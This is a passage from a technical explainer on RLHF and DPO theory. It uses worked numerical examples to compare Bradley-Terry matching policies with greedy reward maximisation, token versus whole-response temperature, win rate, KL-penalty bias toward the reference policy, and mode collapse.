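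With two responses, matching gives each one as often as raters prefer it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, call this proportional representation. They motivate it with an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the other three answers get 20%, 15% and 10%. A model could reproduce those shares, but with more than two answers, pairwise comparisons do not determine them. Suppose 84 raters each have a fixed ranking of A, B and C:

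| Ranking | Raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 |
| A, C, B | 21 |
| B, A, C | 16 |
| B, C, A | 12 |

Of these raters, 56 prefer A to B, 72 prefer A to C, and 63 prefer B to C, which gives the frequencies 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4 from the running example. Two thirds of the raters have A as their favourite, one third have B, and none have C. The Bradley-Terry policy still outputs C 10% of the time, because some raters prefer it to A and some prefer it to B. In the Plackett-Luce population of the previous section, which has the same pairwise frequencies, C is the favourite of exactly 10% of raters. Pairwise frequencies therefore don't determine how many raters have each response as their favourite, so a developer who wants to reproduce that distribution has to ask raters for their favourites.

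### Why maximising reward gives the greedy policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is to train a policy to maximise its expected reward, the average reward of the responses it samples. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy is the greedy one. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward of any response. Since the probabilities sum to 1, a policy falls short of $r_{\max}$ by

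$$r_{\max} - \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl(r_{\max} - r(y)\bigr)$$

No term on the right is negative, so no policy can have an expected reward above $r_{\max}$. A policy reaches $r_{\max}$ only if it gives every lower-reward response probability zero. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them reaches $r_{\max}$. Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial. They assume that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

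Maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the top response, however small its lead. Xiao and colleagues give the case of two responses that raters prefer 51% and 49% of the time. If the prompt asks for a drink suggestion and these responses are coffee and tea, coffee's reward is higher by $\log(51/49)$, or 0.04. Each percentage point of probability moved from tea to coffee raises the expected reward by 0.0004, so maximisation moves all of it. A policy that matches the raters' preferences suggests tea 49% of the time, and its expected reward is only 0.02 lower than that of the greedy policy, which always suggests coffee.

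In the example with A, B and C, the greedy policy has an expected reward of 1.79 and the Bradley-Terry policy 1.40. (These levels depend on setting C's reward to zero, but the difference between them does not.) The greedy policy has an entropy of 0 and the Bradley-Terry policy 0.90. Adding entropy to expected reward reverses the order, with 1.79 for the greedy policy and 2.30 for the Bradley-Terry policy. No policy has a higher sum. To see why, write $\pi^*$ for the Bradley-Terry policy, so that $r(y) = \log \pi^*(y) + \log Z$. Then

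$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + H(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} + \log Z = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal, so only the Bradley-Terry policy reaches the maximum of $\log Z$, which here is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The greedy policy falls short by 0.51, which is its KL divergence from the Bradley-Terry policy.

The word "optimal" in "Bradley-Terry-optimal policy" therefore means that the policy makes the raters' choices most probable when its own log-probabilities serve as the rewards, as follows from the theorem by Dumoulin and colleagues. It does not mean that the policy earns the most reward. If raters compare A, B and C equally often, the Bradley-Terry policy has an average loss of 0.536 per comparison, the lowest of any policy. The greedy policy gives B a probability of zero, which implies that B never beats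 A, so a single win for B over A makes its loss infinite.

### A family of policies between uniform and greedy

Raising each strength to a power $t$ before normalising gives a family of policies that includes both the Bradley-Terry policy and, in the limit, the greedy one:

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{s_y^{\,t}}{\sum_{y'} s_{y'}^{\,t}}$$

At $t = 0$, every response is equally likely. At $t = 1$, the policy matches raters' preferences. As $t$ grows, the strongest response outweighs the rest by an increasing factor, and its probability approaches 1. For A, B and C:

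| Power $t$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Entropy | Reward plus entropy | Average loss on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 2.06 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 0.626 |
| Greedy limit | 1, 0, 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 | infinite |

Expected reward rises down the table, while the last two columns are best at $t = 1$. For any positive $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy that maximises expected reward plus $1/t$ times entropy, by the proof above with $t\,r(y)$ in place of $r(y)$. Giving entropy a weight of $1/2$ therefore produces the policy at $t = 2$, and giving it no weight produces the greedy policy.

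In a choice between two responses $a$ and $b$, the power $t$ multiplies the difference in reward, so the policy gives $a$ with probability $\sigma(t(r_a - r_b))$. Large powers turn clear majorities into near-certainties. At $t = 10$, a response that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues calculate this figure for a common RLHF setting, assuming the reference policy gives the two responses equally often. A narrow majority needs a larger power to become a near-certainty. The 51% preference for coffee becomes 60% at $t = 10$ and 98% at $t = 100$.

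A language model writes one token at a time, and its sampling temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier tokens. At temperature $1/t$, the model raises each possible next token's probability to the power $t$, rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this is not the same as raising the probability of the whole response to the power $t$.

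In a two-token example adapted from the paper, with words in place of letters and probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, a model answers an offer with "No thanks" 44% of the time, "Yes please" 28% and "Yes thanks" 28%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises "No thanks", the most likely response, to 56%. A temperature of one half lowers it to 39%, because it squares the probabilities of each token separately. The first token is "No" with probability 44% and "Yes" with probability 56%, so squaring favours "Yes". The second token doesn't reverse this, because "please" and "thanks" remain equally likely after "Yes".

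The difference comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the probability of a response $y$ under token-level temperature as

$$\frac{p(y)^t}{\prod_i Z_i(y_{<i})}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's original probability for the response and $Z_i$ is the rescaling factor at token $i$, which depends on the tokens before it. A power over whole responses divides by the same number for all of them. The two methods agree only if the product of the factors is the same for every response. In the example, the product is half as large for the two "Yes" responses, which doubles their weight relative to "No thanks".

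Sampling token by token at a temperature of 1 gives each response its correct probability. At other temperatures, the model's outputs generally no longer match raters' preferences or follow the power family. Changing the temperature can even move the odds of a pair in the wrong direction. For example, if "No thanks" is 1.6 times as likely as "Yes please" at a temperature of 1, squaring the probabilities of whole responses, as the power family does at a temperature of one half, raises that ratio to 2.56. Sampling token by token at that temperature can instead lower it to 1.28.

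The choice also affects text quality. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. After preference training with DPO, the model kept reusing the same doctor's name and family relationship. Raising the token temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many non-words. Training a model towards a policy with a temperature of 2 over whole responses increased variety by a similar amount, with much less damage to the text. (Their policy also depends on the reference policy, so it isn't a member of the family in the table.) Unlike token temperature, a temperature over whole responses preserves the order in which the model ranks them.

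Sampling from a power of whole-response probabilities takes more work, because the normalising constant is again a sum too large to compute. Karan and Du avoid computing it by using a random walk, as Sanborn and Griffiths did, but without a human judge. Each step rewrites the response from a random position to the end, then accepts or rejects the new version, so the model generates far more text than it returns.

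### Win rate and the unbeatable greedy policy

Developers often evaluate a policy by its win rate, the probability that raters prefer a response sampled from it to one sampled from an opponent. When the greedy policy plays the Bradley-Terry policy in the example, it always gives A, while its opponent gives A, B or C. Counting identical responses as half a win, it wins

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{6}{7} = 0.586$$

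or 58.6% of comparisons. The full set of results, including the uniform policy, is:

| Policy | Against uniform | Against Bradley-Terry | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67.5% | 58.6% | 50% |
| Bradley-Terry | 59.3% | 50% | 41.4% |
| Uniform | 50% | 40.7% | 32.5% |

The greedy policy has the best result in every column. This holds for any opponent, as long as raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Let the opponent be any policy $\mu$. A fixed response $y$ beats it with probability

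$$\sum_b \mu(b)\,\sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(b)\bigr)$$

The logistic function is increasing, so raising $r(y)$ raises every term with a positive weight. The response with the highest reward therefore does best against every opponent. A policy that mixes responses has the average of their win rates, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The greedy policy, which always gives the highest-reward response, also has at least an even chance of winning against any other response. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, there may be no response with at least an even chance against every other.

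How much worse a matching policy does than the greedy policy depends on the strengths. For coffee and tea, the greedy policy wins only 50.5% of comparisons against the matching one. If one response has a strength of 100 and a thousand others each have a strength of 1, the matching policy still gives every pair of responses in exactly the right ratio, but it gives the best response only 9% of the time, and the greedy policy beats it in 95% of comparisons.

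Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data justify without further assumptions. They set two conditions on any score that depends on a policy, an opponent, a set of prompts and the raters' preferences. Preference-consistency requires that, when there is one prompt and the policy and opponent each always give the same response, the score is an increasing function $h$ of the probability that raters prefer the policy's response. Prevalence-consistency requires that the score for a mixture of policies, opponents or prompts is the weighted average of the scores for its components. For example, a policy that behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time must score 70% of the first model's score plus 30% of the second's.

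These conditions leave only one kind of score. Any policy over a finite set of responses is a mixture of policies that each give a single response, and the same is true of the opponent. Prevalence-consistency reduces the score to an average over single pairs, and preference-consistency determines the score of each pair. For one prompt, the result is

$$\sum_y \sum_b \pi(y)\,\mu(b)\,h\bigl(P(y \succ b)\bigr)$$

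With $h(p) = p$, this is ordinary win rate. With $h(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ and Bradley-Terry preferences, each term is a difference in reward, so the score is the policy's expected reward minus the opponent's. Expected reward therefore passes the test when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the greedy policy maximises every score of this kind against every opponent, since the argument requires only that $h$ be increasing.

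Ranking accuracy is an inadequate measure because it ignores how often the model produces the responses it ranks. For example, a model might produce response A 2% of the time, B 1% and C 97%, where C is the worst response but the recorded comparisons include only A and B. The model ranks A and B correctly and even produces them in the right ratio, but it nearly always produces C.

Closeness to the Bradley-Terry policy also fails prevalence-consistency, for a different reason. Suppose a policy's score is its KL divergence from the Bradley-Terry policy, where lower is better. Policies that always give A, B or C score 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 respectively. Prevalence-consistency would require a 60/30/10 mixture of them to score the average, 0.90, but that mixture is the Bradley-Terry policy, which scores zero. No score that averages in this way can make the Bradley-Terry policy the only optimum,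 because a mixture never scores better than its best component.

The disagreement is therefore about the averaging condition. Zhang and Ranganath defend it by arguing that a score should weight responses by how often the model generates them. KL divergence also weights responses that way, but the value it assigns to each response depends on how often the model generates it. The condition rules this out by assuming that a response is worth the same however often the model repeats it. Someone who cares only about the next answer can accept that assumption, but anyone who wants a model's answers to reflect the range of raters' views has to reject it. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem shows that wanting a matching policy requires a value judgment beyond "preferred responses are better", but it doesn't show that the judgment is wrong.

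Some researchers train a policy in a two-player game, in which each side tries to win comparisons against the other, but this does not make the policy match pairwise frequencies. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such games. With the ordinary payoff, if one response beats every other in a majority of comparisons, the only solution is to give that response every time. Under Bradley-Terry preferences without ties, this is the greedy policy. A player mixes responses at a solution only if they all do equally well against the opponent. Against the Bradley-Terry policy in the example, A wins 59% of comparisons, B 43% and C 21%, so a player facing that policy would switch to A. The paper also considers payoffs that are other functions of the preference frequency, and proves that no smooth payoff a developer could learn from comparisons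 guarantees the matching policy as the unique solution, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

The greedy policy is unbeatable only when it uses the true rewards. Developers can approach it by sampling $N$ responses and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* on 1,319 school mathematics problems with three language models, using up to 512 stored responses per problem. As $N$ grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because choosing from more responses with an imperfect reward model increasingly selects for its errors.

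Training can also fail to reach the policy it aims for. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters to win comparisons, using a simulated judge so that they knew the true preference probabilities. In one version, they trained on those probabilities with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, this should have produced a policy close to unbeatable, but on one of the two datasets the trained model won only 42% of comparisons against the starting model. Across all versions, the win rate was better predicted by how well training had minimised its loss than by the choice of target.

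## What RLHF and DPO aim at instead

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise reward alone. The usual RLHF objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The positive coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. The best policy under this objective is

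$$\pi_{\text{KL}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,s_y^{1/\beta}}{Z_\beta}$$

where $Z_\beta$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. It is the Bradley-Terry policy when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Otherwise it usually mixes the raters' preferences with the habits the model had before preference training.

### How the reference policy enters the optimum

To see that $\pi_{\text{KL}}$ is the best policy, take the logarithm of its formula and solve for the reward:

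$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{KL}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z_\beta$$

Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{KL}})$$

Only $\pi_{\text{KL}}$ reaches the maximum, by the same reasoning as for reward plus entropy in the previous section. Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same task as matching $\pi_{\text{KL}}$, rather than the Bradley-Terry-optimal policy.

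For any two responses, the target odds are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{KL}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{KL}}(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{s_a}{s_b}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The raters' odds are $s_a/s_b$, so the target's odds can differ from them because of the exponent or the reference ratio. If the reference policy is uniform, the ratio is 1 and the target belongs to the power family from the previous section, with $t = 1/\beta$.

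*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in a way that makes the bias easy to see:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If the objective had only the entropy term alongside the reward, with $\beta = 1$, it would lead to the Bradley-Terry policy. The other term adds $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to each response's reward, which favours responses the model already tended to write.

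Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so that it most often gives the response raters like least. With strengths 6, 3 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, the numerators are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the target is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Other values of $\beta$ give:

| $\beta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | A's share against B | A's share against C | B's share against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
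| Infinite (reference policy) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.24, 0.42 | 59% | 45% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.19, 0.06 | 80% | 92% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.00000005 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Raters' choices | | 67% | 86% | 75% |

No single value of $\beta$ corrects all three pairs, because the reference policy distorts each pair by a different amount. A against B is correct only at $\beta = 1$, B against C only at 0.5, and A against C only at 0.62.

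A non-uniform reference policy leads to the Bradley-Terry policy only if its probabilities are proportional to $s_y^{1 - 1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, they would have to be inversely proportional to the strengths. Starting from a model that already matches raters doesn't help either. With $\beta = 1$, a reference policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, because the new probabilities are proportional to the squared strengths.

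### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that the reference policy's bias can be severe enough to erase a preference. They consider two responses at a time. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the first response's share of the pair under the reference policy, and $p_{\text{reward}}$ its share under the reward model, with rewards divided by $\beta$. Its share under the RLHF optimum is

$$p_{\text{RLHF}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{reward}}}{p_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{reward}} + (1 - p_{\text{ref}})(1 - p_{\text{reward}})}$$

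As $p_{\text{ref}}$ approaches 0 or 1, so does $p_{\text{RLHF}}$, for any fixed $p_{\text{reward}}$ strictly between them. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

They describe it as a loss of minority opinions, but the formula can also suppress the majority opinion. Suppose a model suggests coffee 99 times for every time it suggests tea. If 80% of raters prefer tea, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ still suggests coffee 96% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes the raters' odds outweigh the model's, but the optimum then suggests coffee only about once in 10,000 times, even though 20% of raters prefer it.

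To measure how lopsided reference policies are, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt in a preference dataset and computed $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the pair. With both language models they tested, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the shares were mostly close to 0 or 1. The reward model's shares for the same pairs were spread much more evenly. The cause is unclear, but differences in length probably contribute, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

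These shares show that a reference policy can easily outweigh the reward model's preference between two particular texts. They don't show that a whole opinion vanishes, because a model can give each sentence recommending tea a tiny probability and still recommend tea often, in many different wordings.

Xiao and colleagues also measured the mismatch after training, as the average KL divergence from a trained model's shares to the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$, it was 2.23, about the same as for a model that always chose a response to which the reward model gave an 11% chance. The divergence fell to 1.98 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.53 at $\beta = 0.1$, measured each time against rewards divided by $\beta$. The formula predicts a decrease because a lower $\beta$ gives the reference policy less weight. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model's measured divergence from the reference policy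 was only 0.01, so most of the mismatch probably existed before training.

Stopping training early can reduce the bias, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it cannot correct the objective, whose optimum is biased even with a perfect reward model. They propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term.

### Weak penalties and equal rewards

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the objective has a single optimum, which also gives every response a nonzero probability. But that probability can be very small. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives C about once in 20 million responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the expected-reward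 term. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers must tune it carefully to keep the policy from degenerating.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the odds formula to work out when the optimum itself concentrates on few responses. One cause is a weak penalty, such as a $\beta$ of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used. With that $\beta$, if the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. An entropy bonus with the same small weight has the same effect, so a uniform reference policy would not help.

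According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, early RLHF work on language models adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the policy had moved too far from the reference policy and lowering it when it had moved too little. These adjustments also changed the target. Developers now mostly use a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty, which makes the greedy policy the target.

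$\beta$ can also determine which response is the most common. In the example, C is the most common response when $\beta$ is above 1.63, and A is when $\beta$ is below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a small artificial problem with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower probability under the reference policy. The formula predicts that, as $\beta$ falls, the optimum switches from the first region to the second at about 0.132. The trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

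The other cause of concentration is equal rewards. In mathematics training, for example, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect one 0. When $r(a) = r(b)$, the strengths cancel in the odds formula, so the two responses keep their reference ratio at every $\beta$. If the reference model reaches a correct answer by one method 99 times as often as by another, the optimum preserves that ratio. The Bradley-Terry policy would produce two equally rewarded responses equally often.

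GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Most runs learned to give valid answers. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, across a range of $\beta$ values. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between the two answers. This explains why training doesn't even them out, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. Unless the starting model almost never gave 2, training must have removed some variety that the optimum would have kept.

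Their remedy changes the reward of every response above a chosen quality threshold. Let $z$ be the good response that the reference policy gives most often. Each good response $y$ gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\bigl(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$$

The last term cancels the reference probability, so all the good responses become equally likely at the optimum. In many runs of the two-number task, the model then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The new target restores variety but doesn't match preferences. If A and B both pass the threshold, it makes them equally likely, even though raters prefer A to B two times in three.

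### Why other divergences do not remove the bias

KL divergence belongs to a larger family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function $f$ of their ratio:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the usual KL penalty. For a smooth, strictly convex $f$, setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero gives, for every response that keeps a positive probability,

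$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Xiao and colleagues write this result without $\lambda$, which factors out only for KL divergence, but their conclusion survives the correction. The reference probability multiplies a function of the reward alone. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their reference ratio whatever the choice of $f$, while matching requires them to be equally likely.

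Other choices of $f$ can introduce a further error. Take the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which corresponds to $f(u) = -\log u$. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the usual KL penalty gives the Bradley-Terry policy of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The reversed penalty gives 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14, which makes B only 1.9 times as likely as C instead of three times. Xiao and colleagues show that the usual KL penalty is essentially the only f-divergence that avoids this error.

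Researchers disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters for variety. GX-Chen and colleagues find that it matters less than the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that it is important for preserving variety in models trained on checkable answers and has been neglected. Such models often become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several. Both positions can be right if a different divergence helps during training or when rewards differ.

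### DPO has the same target

DPO skips the reward model, but it starts from the same optimum. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, solved the formula for $\pi_{\text{KL}}$ to express the reward in terms of the policy, as in the proof above. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

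The unknown $Z_\beta$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. DPO trains the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under this formula. The ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's replaces the reward model.

With enough comparisons of every pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted frequencies equal the true ones. The expression inside $\sigma$ must then equal $\log(s_a/s_b)$ for every pair, which gives the RLHF odds formula again. Dumoulin and colleagues state the result in terms of the annotator's implicit preference distribution $p^*$:

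$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, DPO's best policy is therefore 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing by the reference probabilities gives 2.5, 1.25 and 0.42, which are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. These ratios predict every pairwise frequency perfectly, including B winning 75% of its comparisons with C, but the policy produces B and C equally often. A policy can therefore minimize the DPO loss even when its own probabilities don't match the raters' choices.

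Dumoulin and colleagues checked the formula with the same simulated annotator as before, whose preferences peak at −2.5 and 2.5. The reference policy was close to a broad normal curve centred on zero. They ran DPO with $\beta$ set to 1, 4 and 16, and each resulting distribution closely followed the formula's prediction. At $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that −2.5 is about 2.7 times as likely as 2.5, in line with the annotator's preference. At $\beta = 16$, it predicts that the two are almost equally likely, as they are under the reference policy. They did not test values of $\beta$ below 1, where small differences in reward have the largest effects.

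### Where DPO and RLHF come apart

Two methods with the same optimum can still produce different policies from real data. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when data are unlimited, but that with limited data DPO can drift towards always giving one response. When raters have compared each pair only once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the winner's odds grow, just as it does for a reward model fitted to one-sided results. The reference policy affects where those odds start but does not limit their growth. In RLHF, the restraints on the reward model usually keep the rewards finite, so the KL penalty gives the policy a target with finite odds.

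One alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), stops the drift by pulling the winner's odds, relative to the reference policy, towards a fixed value. It also changes the target to a distribution proportional to the reference probability times $e^{w(y)/\beta}$, where $w(y)$ is the response's win rate against the policy that supplied the comparisons. With uniform reference and comparison policies and $\beta = 1$, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27, which do not match the raters' frequencies.

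Developers can also run DPO online, collecting judgments on new responses from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, under Bradley-Terry preferences, the RLHF optimum is still a stationary point, where the average update is zero. This is because DPO at that policy already predicts the right preference frequency for every pair, whichever pairs are sampled. The result does not guarantee that training will reach this point.

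Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred response $w$ more often than the rejected response $l$, which requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} > -\frac{r(w) - r(l)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the pair B and C lies exactly on this boundary at $\beta = 1$. The left side is $\log(0.2/0.6)$, or −1.10, and the right side is $-\log 3$, also −1.10. At $\beta = 2$ the condition fails, and the optimal policy produces C 42% of the time and B 24%, even though three quarters of raters prefer B to C.

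The condition correctly identifies when the target reverses a majority preference, but it does not distinguish DPO's optimum from RLHF's, because the substitution behind DPO works whichever response the optimum favours. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and $\beta = 2$, both methods still have optimal probabilities of 0.34, 0.24 and 0.42. Yang and colleagues observe that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases, and they regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and the penalty.

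Their analysis of training is more useful. DPO can lower its loss by making the preferred response more likely than it was, even if the rejected response remains the more likely of the two. The updates also weaken during training. For a comparison that B won against C, DPO weights the update by 1/2 at the start. At $\beta = 2$, the weight has fallen to 1/10 by the time B and C are equally likely, so training may stall while the policy still favours C.

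Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization, a modified loss that requires a larger margin for the preferred response. They prove that, with a large enough margin, the optimal policy produces every recorded winner more often than the loser. This is impossible if the data include both a win for A over B and a win for B over A, as they will when raters disagree. The guarantee also covers only which response is more likely, so the odds can still be wrong. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, against 28.9% for DPO. Its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 was about half a percentage point before adjusting for length and 1.5 points after. These figures measure win rate, which a policy can raise by moving away from the Bradley-Terry policy.

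### The reference policy as a prior

Xiao and colleagues treat the reference policy's influence as a bias, but others consider it the purpose of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the RLHF optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence that updates it.

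Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, make the evidence more concrete by imagining a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is good, with the chance of a yes proportional to the response's strength. For example, A, B and C might receive a yes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reference policy generates responses and a judge discards every one that gets a no, the remaining A, B and C responses make up 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06 of all the responses generated. Rescaled to sum to 1, these proportions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which is the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$. Pandey and colleagues prove the general result for Bradley-Terry rewards.

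In the same picture, $1/\beta$ is the number of independent yes verdicts required. Requiring two squares the probabilities and produces the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$, while requiring ten produces the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who collects one set of preferences and trains with $\beta = 0.1$ is in effect counting the same evidence ten times.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for the Bayesian reading. First, maximising reward without a KL penalty makes a model's text less fluent and less varied, and would do so even if the reward were perfect and training explored every response. Second, methods that match a similar target distribution without reinforcement learning give results comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing $\beta$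 and does not yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

The Bayesian view also usefully separates choosing a target from reaching it. Pandey and colleagues trained a model towards the posterior using 32 responses per prompt, weighted by reward. On a dialogue task, another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's own in 74% of comparisons, compared with 67% for a version of DPO that used the same reward model and number of responses. Both methods aim at a posterior of the same form, so the gain is evidence of better training but does not show that the posterior is the right target.

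Whether the prior belongs in the target depends on what it contains. A language model has learned grammar and facts that a reward model may judge badly, and Xiao and colleagues' own method uses the reference policy to keep its text readable. But the prior also contains the model's tendency to suggest coffee, and Bayes' rule multiplies that in too. The posterior describes the model's own responses after the reward model has filtered them, which is different from how often raters prefer one response to another.

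Dumoulin and colleagues offer another defence, which is that annotators might be judging how much a response improves on what the model already does. In that case, B could beat C three times in four because the annotator wants B's probability to rise from 0.2 to 0.25 and C's to fall from 0.6 to 0.25. These changes multiply B's probability by 1.25 and C's by about 0.42, a ratio of 3 to 1. On this reading, with $\beta = 1$, the annotator's ideal distribution is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and DPO recovers it exactly.

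The recorded choices are identical under both readings, so no amount of data from one reference policy can decide between them. The readings make different predictions only when the reference policy changes. If annotators judge improvement, their choice between the same two texts should depend on how often the current model writes each one, which annotators who see only the texts cannot directly know.

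## Training objectives whose optimum is the Bradley-Terry policy

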